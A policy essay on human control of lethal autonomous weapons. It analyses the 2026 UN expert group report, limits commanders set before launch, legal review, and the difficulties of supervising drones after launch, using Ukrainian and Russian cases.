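| Measure in the drafts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control needed to comply with the law | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
| A responsible chain of command | In the 3 September draft, and not among the losses delegates listed |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Not among the losses delegates listed |
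| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Not among the losses delegates listed |
| People understand the weapon's use and effects | Softened: people must be able to understand them |
| Measures against bias | Kept in some form, though Mexico wanted firmer wording |
| Due regard for ethics | Dropped |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Dropped |
| Use only against military objects | Dropped by July |
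| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Dropped |
| Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Dropped, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Dropped |

Three of these rows are based on what was not said, which is weak evidence. Norway said that the report lists only "some measures" for keeping control and gave examples of what is missing, so other measures may be missing too. Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, was still asking for precise limits on time, area and type of target, and for the ability to disable a weapon immediately. If the adopted report covers these points, it probably does so loosely.

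The rule on mission parameters seems to have been dropped in the last hours before the report was adopted. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a subparagraph on the subject on 4 September, shortly before the adoption. A week later, France and Norway listed such a rule among the elements missing from the report. Its loss matters a good deal for weapons that search for their targets. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to hunt for radars in a ten-kilometre square, after checking that the square contains no villages. If the munition finds nothing and extends its own search to the next valley, the commander's check no longer covers the place where it attacks. IHL still applies there, but the report no longer contains the specific safeguard against this.

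The deletion of predictability and the three terms alongside it is harder to judge. Some delegations had objected, fairly, that these are not agreed terms in IHL and that states read them differently. Roff and Moyes met the same difficulty with their own list. But "control" has no agreed measure either, and it stayed in. The resulting report calls for people to exercise judgement over a weapon but does not call for the weapon to be predictable enough to judge.

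The ICRC called the lack of specific operational guidance "a missed opportunity". Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement in practice, and Cuba regretted the absence of any reference to *meaningful* human judgement and control. Even so, most of the disappointed states thought they had enough to start negotiating a real instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached the same view, but noted that the final report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks.

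### Judgement and control

The December draft referred to "human judgement and control". After the adoption, the chair, the United States, Brazil, Norway, Singapore and the ICRC all spoke of "control and human judgment". In the new order, only judgement is clearly described as human. This makes it easier to treat control and judgement as separate, although nobody at the September meeting suggested that a machine could supply the control. The United States praised the report for explaining how the two concepts relate.

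Judgement is a person's assessment of an attack, for example that a radar is a military objective and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Control is the power to determine what the weapon does, by limiting, redirecting or stopping it. A person can have one without much of the other. A commander who studies an area carefully and then launches a Harpy has exercised judgement, but has no control over which radar it strikes. The ten-second operator had some control, because withholding approval would have prevented the strike, but had almost nothing on which to base a judgement.

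*Command Responsibility* (2021), a legal article that proposes a definition of meaningful human control, suggests why governments care about the wording. The United States and others may take the phrase to require measures that carry out the commander's intent and keep human judgement over the use of force. States more hesitant about autonomous weapons may take it to require direct human control of every possible action. A well-planned Harpy mission could be acceptable under the first reading but not under the second.

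In den Bosch had put the same problem to delegations in questions that Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces. He asked whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand, and which features of the situation should decide this. If Italy's description is right, the adopted report accepts indirect control. Türkiye went further in its statement on 4 September, saying that states should not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

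Judgement requires more than control does when an operator is deciding whether to trust a machine. A stop button is enough to give the operator control, but using it well requires knowing something about the target, the surroundings and the machine's errors. Several of the deleted measures would have helped operators gain that knowledge.

### A requirement in itself, or a means to something else

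Governments also disagree about whether human control is a legal requirement in its own right or one way to make sure that an attack complies with international humanitarian law.

Suppose a navy can show that an autonomous weapon hunting warships in an empty stretch of ocean makes fewer wrongful attacks than a human crew would. If human control is only a means of complying with the law, the navy may reduce it as the weapon improves, perhaps to very little. But if control is a requirement in itself, a person must still govern the attacks, however good the weapon's record is.

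Austria comes close to treating control as a requirement in itself. At the September meeting that the United Nations transcribed, it said that humans "must always remain in control" and warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control, and an instrument that effectively preserves the human element. The ICRC wants binding rules that add to existing IHL. In a position paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, the ICRC (2026) objects on ethical and humanitarian as well as legal grounds to the loss of human control over life and death.

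The United States described control and human judgement as necessary for "upholding compliance with IHL". Türkiye said more explicitly that the references to them create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and that "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Russia accepts that human control is an important part of compliance, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm in war.

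The weakness of Russia's position is that if every government defines control for itself, it is hard to see how any government could fail to have it. Supporters of the opposing view have to explain what human control adds when a machine would make fewer mistakes. Their usual answers are ethical. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, hold that a moral agent should make life-and-death decisions, however accurate the alternative. The deletion of "ethical considerations" may therefore matter more than it seems to, because it removes from the text the strongest reasons for treating control as an independent requirement.

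The agreed formula is a compromise. It ties human control to compliance with the law, as the United States and Türkiye prefer, but presents control as needed, not merely useful. A government that wanted to dispense with human control of the ocean weapon would have to argue that the weapon could be used lawfully without it, and the formula does not clearly rule out that argument.

### What the person is supposed to control

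A requirement to control a weapon is also unclear if it is unclear what counts as part of the weapon. Sari argues on EJIL: Talk! that the agreed definition does not settle this. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts, which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without that data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon.

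The adopted wording refers instead to weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch maintained that this conveys the same meaning and avoids terms that delegations understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because parts can operate together much more loosely than they do in an integrated system. The definition also depends on what a combination is *capable* of, so a literal reading might count individual sensors and computers in a network as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could contribute to selecting a target. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

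How broadly a weapon system is defined matters to whoever supervises the attack. Suppose a drone's camera detects a vehicle, a computer at headquarters classifies it and a separate launcher fires. The launcher's crew may understand their own equipment perfectly but have no idea how often the classifier is wrong. If the system were defined as the launcher alone, their knowledge would look sufficient. A definition that includes the camera and the classifier is harder to apply, but it is better in this respect because it would show that nobody at the launcher can judge the part of the system most likely to make the mistake.

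### What the November conference had to decide

By September 2026 states mainly disagreed about what to do with the report. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for a legally binding instrument, but according to ThePrint, in den Bosch said states would realistically miss it. A year earlier, 42 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. This time Brazil made a similar call on behalf of 47 countries, and Algeria did so for the African members. Ireland said this amounted to a majority of the CCW's members.

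The group decides by consensus, so a majority cannot settle the matter. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and India asked for more time. The United States expected the work to need a mandate of several years and suggested subgroups on particular legal and technical issues. Singapore, which shares the hope for binding rules, argued that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out of it. This is perhaps the best argument for patience, although waiting also lets those states determine how fast the talks proceed.

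The expert group recommended that the review conference endorse the agreed elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue, according to in den Bosch's remarks in the United Nations transcript of the September meeting. Since the elements do not prejudge the nature of any instrument, endorsing them would not commit any state to a treaty. Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not serve even as a step towards a binding instrument.

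Switzerland said that merely renewing the old mandate would not match the urgency of the issue. It wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. The ICRC called for negotiations on a new protocol, binding on states that joined it, and told delegates that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for new law on autonomous weapons, had organised a side event in March, listed by UNODA as *Inflection Point at the CCW*. The event was about the chance that the conference gave states to act after a decade of talks.

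The rules on predictability and mission parameters could return in any later negotiations. Norway and the ICRC argued in September that negotiators should settle the outstanding issues while drafting the instrument. Within the CCW, though, the delegations that objected to those rules would take part again, and any of them could still block consensus.

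## Limits set before launch

Before launching a weapon that will choose its own target, a commander can decide what kinds of object may trigger it, where it may search, for how long, and how many times it may strike, but cannot control the choice of target. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems lists the same four limits.

Without such limits, the commander would have too much to foresee. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole period. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that began at activation, reasoning that people must make the legal assessments and that nobody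 makes any once the weapon is active. Sari would let part of the assessment wait until the weapon has found an object. On either view, limits make the assessment easier because they leave the commander fewer possible strikes to consider.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to find mobile rocket launchers, which sit on truck chassis and look rather like large civilian trucks.

### What may trigger the weapon

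Restricting the types of target a weapon can attack reduces two kinds of error. The weapon may misidentify a civilian object as a target, or it may attack a correctly identified object that is no longer a lawful target.

The second error arises because an object can gain or lose its legal status as a military objective without looking any different. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a hill may become one because of its location, a hotel because troops are staying in it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. The hotel loses that status when the troops leave, although it looks the same from the air. The ICRC's bus also loses it once it stops carrying soldiers, but a profile based on its shape and heat would match it just as well as before.

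To address this error, the ICRC proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. This limit would also reduce mistaken identity, because purpose-built military equipment tends to look less like civilian objects. The ICRC points out that a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers, however, may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

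The rule would still allow the mission against the rocket launchers, because they are military by nature, even though they resemble civilian trucks. Knowing that a target is a launcher also doesn't establish who is standing beside it, or whether its crew has just climbed out to surrender. The rule would also put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy moved around in ordinary pickups. The army could not send autonomous weapons after them, and would have to find the pickups and choose which to attack by other means.

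The other proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. Recognition errors are only one reason for it. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look, to a sensor, much like one preparing to shoulder a weapon. States also disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC cites research in which France and Belgium take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian stealing weapons from a military base is a lawful target if the motive is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain, and a camera cannot detect motive. If an army used such weapons in swarms, they could be expected to strike many soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering. The ICRC thinks this might amount to fighting on the basis that there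 will be no survivors, which the law forbids.

People also misread surrenders, and the ICRC accepts that they already find these judgements hard. But its argument would hold even if a sensor recognised every soldier perfectly, because recognising soldiers does not establish which of them the law protects at that moment. A ban on targeting people directly also has a precedent, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Its obvious weakness is that it would do little for vehicle crews, who can also surrender.

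Both rules could still be included in a later agreement. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the 128 states at the review conference agreed on 21 November to spend two years drafting an international instrument. That decision fell well short of the binding ban many of them wanted.

### Where, for how long and how often

A smaller area contains fewer civilian vehicles for the weapon to mistake for launchers, and the commander is more likely to know it well. A staff can perhaps study ten square kilometres of road and farmland from recent drone video, but will struggle to study a hundred. However, the weapon can still make mistakes inside the boundary, and civilians can still enter it. The ICRC therefore also wants a limit on situations of use, which would allow commanders to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian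 objects are present.

A time limit reduces the risk that a weapon will act on outdated information. An hour after launch, the road is probably still much as the drone saw it, but by the next morning it may not be. States were already worried about this in 1907, when they agreed rules for automatic sea mines. Some of those rules required mines to become harmless once the user had lost control of them. A time limit does not correct errors already present at launch. If the intelligence was wrong, or the target profile also matches grain trucks, the weapon is dangerous from the first minute.

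A cap on the number of strikes limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake, though it doesn't make any single strike more accurate. If the target profile matches a model of truck that a relief agency uses, a weapon with twelve shots could destroy a convoy, while one with a single shot could hit only one truck. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses a similar idea. It exempts a weapon from its ban if, among other conditions, the weapon has fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object and able to destroy or deactivate itself electronically. A cap on each weapon achieves little if the commander launches many of them.

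The number of strikes also affects the proportionality assessment, because commanders need to know which strikes they may weigh together. If several munitions attack the radars of one air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh the harm from each strike against the advantage expected from the whole attack. Strikes with no such connection must each be justifiable separately. Without a limit on the number of strikes, the commander has no obvious whole attack against which to weigh the harm.

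### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. A commander could estimate the number of civilian vehicles that the munition will attack by mistake as:

expected wrongful engagements = civilian vehicles met per square kilometre per hour × area in square kilometres × hours × false-target rate

The false-target rate is the share of civilian vehicles the weapon encounters that it mistakes for rocket launchers. Suppose this rate is 0.5 percent, and the weapon encounters 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour. Over 100 square kilometres and 2 hours, it would encounter 100 civilian vehicles and attack 0.5 of them on average, or one every two missions. If the commander reduces the area to 10 square kilometres and the time to 1 hour, it would encounter 5 and attack 0.025 on average, or one every forty missions.

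Then fighting breaks out nearby, and displaced people start driving through the area. Traffic rises tenfold.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km², 2 hours | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 km², 1 hour | 5 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 10 km², 1 hour, ten times the traffic | 50 | 0.25 | 22% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of errors. The tighter limits cut the risk to civilian drivers by a factor of twenty, but displaced people then raised it tenfold, even though neither the weapon nor the boundary failed. To bring the expected number back to 0.025, the commander would have to shrink the area to one square kilometre or the time to six minutes.

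Shrinking the area also makes the weapon less likely to find a launcher. If one launcher could be anywhere in the original 100 square kilometres, a randomly chosen tenth of that area has only a one-in-ten chance of containing it. The smaller area prevents most of the errors, but mainly because the weapon leaves most of the ground unsearched. A smaller area is better only if intelligence gives a reason to look there. Time limits work somewhat differently, because once the weapon has searched the whole area, extra hours bring more civilian traffic past it but perhaps no more launchers.

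Capping the first mission at one strike lowers the expected number of wrongful engagements only from 0.5 to about 0.39, because two independent errors on one mission are fairly rare. The number is lower if the weapon uses its strike on a real launcher first. The cap helps much more when errors come in clusters, as they would with the relief convoy.

This calculation counts only mistaken targets, not civilians killed when the weapon correctly attacks a launcher, so it cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate. It also cannot determine how few mistakes are acceptable. The ICRC's requirement that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law seems to rule out even 0.025. Elsewhere in the same position paper, though, the ICRC asks only that users can predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and its example of an indiscriminate attack involves civilian vehicles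 that "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. A commander could probably defend one error in forty missions under the second wording but not the first.

### Testing and legal review

The false-target rate has to come from tests. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, testers would have to show the weapon about 600 civilian vehicles without a single false match to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.5 percent. Those vehicles would also have to resemble the ones on the road in question, since a rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

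The commander needs to know what makes the weapon go wrong as well as how often it does. The ICRC compares this with precision-guided bombs. A crew has to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can defeat satellite guidance with false signals and laser guidance with smoke. For the munition, the commander would need to know how darkness, bad weather and decoys affect the sensor. Good testing reduces uncertainty about the weapon, but not about how many trucks will be on the road that afternoon.

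Legal review is a separate check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider how an armed force would normally use the weapon. They can block the purchase of a weapon that nobody could aim lawfully, or approve a weapon only for use at sea, but they cannot assess an attack that nobody has planned yet. If a software change alters how a weapon selects or engages targets, the state has to review the weapon again, which is difficult for a system that keeps learning.

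Even the initial review may be hard to do well. For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people with operational, legal and technical backgrounds in and around the Dutch military, and concluded that robust reviews of these weapons before use are feasible only to a limited extent. This is modest evidence, but the ICRC also expects significant practical difficulties.

### Before the attack or during it

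At an online UN consultation on 28 May 2025, the chair asked about direct and indirect control. Germany, France, Australia and Brazil said that the law does not always require direct control, according to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before launch. France emphasised the framework people set for the mission, including rules of engagement and limits on time, space and objectives. It added that an operator must be able to monitor the system's reliability during use, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off where feasible.

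Human Rights Watch argued that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It gave the example of proportionality, which requires the person using the weapon to determine whether a specific attack would cause excessive civilian harm, even as the surroundings change rapidly. Limits are therefore less useful the further ahead someone sets them.

The German, French and Australian view is convincing for a weapon that hunts warships in an empty stretch of ocean for an hour. The targets are military by nature, the commander can check the shipping beforehand, and very little is likely to change. Ireland wanted human control over all such weapons, but it also thought they might need less direct control on the open sea than in a city. Keeping a person at a screen for that hour might add some safety, but it is hard to see why the law would always require it.

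The same view works poorly in the rocket-launcher mission once the displaced people arrive. The commander set sensible limits and the weapon stayed within them, yet the risk to civilians is now ten times what the commander accepted. Someone watching the road would have noticed the change. The ICRC also infers from the duty to call off an unlawful attack that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. If the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person step in, they may have had a duty to choose it.

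One difficulty with Human Rights Watch's position is that "the time of attack" could mean several things. If it means the moment of impact, the requirement would also rule out ordinary long-range missiles, whose crews judge proportionality before a flight that may last an hour. The legal test concerns the harm that attackers *expect*, so some gap between judgement and impact is unavoidable. Human Rights Watch does not ask for absolute control, and the phrase "not long before" suggests that it would accept a short gap. The ICRC holds that the attack starts when the weapon is activated. On that view, a commander who assesses everything at activation is judging at the time of attack.

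The disagreement is therefore partly about when an attack begins and partly about how long a commander's judgement remains reliable. No single time limit would suit both the ocean and the road. Germany, France and Australia seem right that direct control is not always necessary. But Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument for populated areas, where a commander can seldom be confident about what will happen in the next hour.

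Human Rights Watch also doubts that armed forces will keep to the easy cases. Supporters of cluster munitions used to argue that it would be safe to use them against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them went on to use them repeatedly in cities and towns. This is a policy argument against relying on limits that a commander can change at will, though it does not show that any particular attack in the desert was wrong. A limit that the manufacturer has built into the weapon would be harder to ignore than one in an order, although a military under pressure might find a way around that too.

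### Advance control directives

Human control before launch requires someone to make the decision properly and answer for it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" for the period when an autonomous system will act without human intervention. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive stating which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. The commander would likewise decide while there was still time to think, because the system will later act too fast for anyone to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

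The directive would describe the system, including its sensors and weak points, and the terrain and weather it suits. It would list the authorised missions and their limits, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. Devitt adds safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged system, and records for a later inquiry, and leaves the details to each state. A military could take some of the content from controls it already has. Australia, for instance, has controls at each stage from design and testing to the decision to use a weapon on a particular operation, and keeps an auditable record of the decisions.

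Devitt says the person who signs must know the system intimately, including how it reasons and what makes it stop, and must be good at reasoning about probabilities and hypothetical situations. If a sensor reports 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, the signer must understand that the figure describes how well the image fits the software's model. The figure may mean very little in fog, or when an enemy has made cardboard cut-outs to fool the sensor.

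Much of this knowledge would come from simulation. Trainers would slow down a fast system until the commander could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. Lawyers, engineers and experienced operators would go through the results with the commander. Medical directives carry more legal weight when patients are well informed and have discussed them with experts over time, and Devitt thinks the same should be true of a commander's authorisation. It would not be valid if the commander received only selected facts or signed under pressure. The signer would also be responsible for what the system fails to do, for example if an autonomous vessel passes people stranded at sea without helping them. More senior officers could rely on a summary, but would still accept ultimate responsibility.

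This requirement is far stricter than the one in the UN report of September 2026, which is met if people *could* understand the weapon. It would also answer Sparrow's complaint better than a general willingness to take the blame, because the officer who accepts responsibility would have had to learn what the weapon does.

Devitt acknowledges a good deal of evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely covered what actually happened. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be restricted to a few functions and cannot change its mind about the agreement. Restricting the functions does help, but the main problem in hospitals was that circumstances changed after the patient had signed, and a machine that follows its instructions exactly has the same problem. There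 is also a moral difference, because a patient signs a directive about their own body, whereas the civilians most at risk from a commander's directive have not agreed to it.

For the rocket-launcher mission, a directive could at least record the traffic figure the commander relied on and a limit above which the authorisation lapses. Staff who saw traffic rise above that limit would then know that the commander's approval no longer applied, but this would protect the drivers only if someone could still contact the weapon and call it off.

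## Supervising and stopping a weapon after launch

The staff can call off the rocket-launcher munition once displaced people reach the road only if they have a working link to it and a display that shows what it has classified as a launcher and why. They also need enough time to understand the display and a stop command that takes effect before impact.

### What it takes to stop a strike

The link is the easiest part to attack. An enemy can jam it by broadcasting a powerful signal on the frequencies that the drone and its operator use. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Russian portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones,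 and hills can block the signal. Portable jammers make supervision especially difficult because they cut the link in the last few hundred metres, just when the camera would give its clearest view of the target.

One remedy is to control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A cable is hardly practical, though, for a drone hunting trucks 200 kilometres behind the front.

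The display can fail even when the link works. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), writes that an interface must let the operator observe the system's status, understand how it will behave, and influence it. A stop button only lets the operator influence it. A useful display for the munition would show the image of the truck, the features that matched the target profile, and the time left before the dive. Puscas cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after a confusing display gave its crew the impression that the aircraft was descending towards them.

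Many of the specialists Puscas draws on think simplifying the display merely hides complexity from the user. Adding panels that explain the software's reasoning gives the operator more to interpret, which can also weaken control. People also can't watch a quiet screen attentively for hours. Puscas mentions some partial remedies, such as asking operators to search for particular objects or prompting them to check the system, but one expert interviewed for the report thought the real solution was to give them meaningful work.

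Even with a good display, an operator needs time to act. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian trucks, has cameras that pick up targets at an average of 300 to 500 metres, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. If a similar drone flew at 100 kilometres an hour, picked up a truck at 400 metres and entered a jammed zone 250 metres from the truck, its operator would have a picture and a link for 150 metres, or about five seconds. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds on small piloted drones, which would leave about three seconds to notice that the truck is full of civilians and send a stop command. These figures come from different drones, so the result is only a rough guide.

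The command must also arrive while the weapon can still act on it. A circling munition can break off and fly on, but a diving one soon reaches a point where it can no longer pull out, and nobody can recall a shell. With the VGI-9, a targeting module that CSIS describes as one of the most widely used in Ukraine, the pilot can make only small adjustments after locking on to a target, and only if the link holds. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires clear procedures for switching off a weapon's autonomous functions. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended must either end the engagement, which can work without a link, or get further input from its operator.

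### Approval, veto and silence

A person in the loop has to approve each attack, while a person on the loop can only veto it. If the operator is attentive and has plenty of time, both rules should produce the same attacks. If the operator doesn't respond, the weapon holds fire under the first rule and attacks under the second.

| Arrangement | If the operator is silent | If the link fails before the operator answers |
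|---|---|---|
| Approval before firing | No attack | No attack; the weapon circles, returns or destroys itself |
| Veto | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead, unless designers have made the weapon abort when it loses contact |

The weapon therefore misses targets when an approval rule fails, and attacks things nobody has checked when a veto rule fails. Many drones in Ukraine combine approval with a *target lock*, in which the operator approves one target and the drone then completes the attack whether or not the link survives. If the link fails at that stage, nobody can withdraw the approval.

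Designers can make a veto safer by having the operator's console send a regular signal and the weapon abort if the signal stops. But then an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack, and a military under heavy jamming will be tempted to remove the safeguard. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which a new version replaced in 2023, set a compromise. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact, it could finish an approved attack but was not to select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected.

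### Drones that finish the attack alone

Target lock is now common in Ukraine. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Business Insider, describes how it works. The operator finds and marks a target, and the drone then tracks it and corrects its own course until impact. The Hornet drone, for example, communicates through a Starlink terminal but can lose the signal in a steep dive, and target lock lets it complete the attack anyway. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, stressed in the report that the operator still makes the final choice of target. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine has installed some of these systems in thousands of drones.

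Autonomous navigation has an obvious military appeal. According to CSIS, it raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so a unit may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The lock reduces human control only a little if it comes late. CSIS describes one module that locks on from a kilometre away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. Civilians can still walk up to a vehicle in that time, but the operator has assessed the target much more recently than a commander who launched a munition an hour earlier.

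The change is larger when the drone must reach its target without contact with its operator. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in trucks. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal followed a programmed route and automatically struck designated targets. People had chosen the targets beforehand, so this was closer to a target lock with a very long delay than to a weapon selecting its own targets. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cited an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

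By 2026, some units had more capable drones. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, interviewed in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, said that its modified drones can recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved. Corps policy lets only the operator decide to strike, because the corps does not want to rely too heavily on AI. Human control therefore depends on a policy that the corps could change quickly.

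Two reports describe drones that attacked without a person choosing the final target. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays what the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about a Ukrainian experiment near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. The drones lost contact on entering a set area, searched for targets and attacked. Ukrainians later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. This is weak evidence of how well the drones chose targets, since wreckage in a combat zone has many possible causes.

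In the other case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that people programmed the approximate destination and that software took over on arrival, recognising objects such as propane tanks and steering towards them, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which relays a New York Times investigation. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. This is good evidence that the drone could select an object by itself, but weaker evidence about whether anyone was steering it that day. Under the UN definition as the chair explained it, the drone might not count as autonomous if planners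 had chosen that particular petrol station.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it also wants each operator to handle more drones. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a quantity called *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends dealing with it. Applied to weapons, their formula is:

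weapons per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a loitering munition can search unattended for 280 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. While it searches, the operator can attend to 14 other munitions, for a total of 15, but then has no spare time in each five-minute cycle.

The formula works only if the munitions need the operator's attention at different times. Trucks often travel in convoys, so twelve munitions might find candidate targets at once. If the operator spends 20 seconds on each, about as long as officers reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza, they will not start reviewing the last one for 220 seconds.

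The default determines what happens during the wait. If the munitions operate under a veto rule and strike after 60 seconds, the operator can review three candidates, and the other nine attacks go ahead unreviewed. Under an approval rule, those nine attacks wait for approval, but a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour will have travelled 3.7 kilometres by the time the operator reaches the last candidate. Reviewing all twelve within a minute would take four operators, although according to the formula one operator can manage fifteen munitions.

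Experiments also suggest that the formula is too optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one person supervising several drones and included the time that drones spend waiting. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay occurred because operators lost track of the situation and were slow to respond when it changed, rather than because drones had to queue. Even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions, which is how a veto works, capacity fell by 36 percent. These reductions would lower the fifteen munitions to about five in the worst case and nine under the exceptions system.

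The overestimate also arises because people return to a robot when they *think* it needs them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could handle. The further the operator's belief was from the robot's real ability, the further the number of robots they could handle fell below the theoretical maximum. An operator who misjudges a munition will either keep checking a good one unnecessarily or get to a poor one too late.

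The numbers reported from the field are lower than fifteen. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit in which one pilot runs a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system that connects a whole group of cargo drones to one interface. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control of each drone only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

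The cargo drones take off one after another, so they should also need a pilot at different times. Commanders can stagger attacks on known targets in the same way, but they cannot schedule when a searching munition will find something. A mistake with cargo also means a lost delivery and perhaps a lost drone. For both reasons, the doubled deliveries are not evidence that one person could check that many targets properly.

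### Whether a veto is worth having at machine speed

Human Rights Watch told the UN consultation in May 2025 that the control a "kill switch" provides depends on how much time the operator has to use it. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, argues that the Phalanx already leaves its crew only seconds, and that software that calculates in nanoseconds would leave no time for meaningful intervention. An operator who cannot understand an attack before it is over cannot make an informed decision to stop it.

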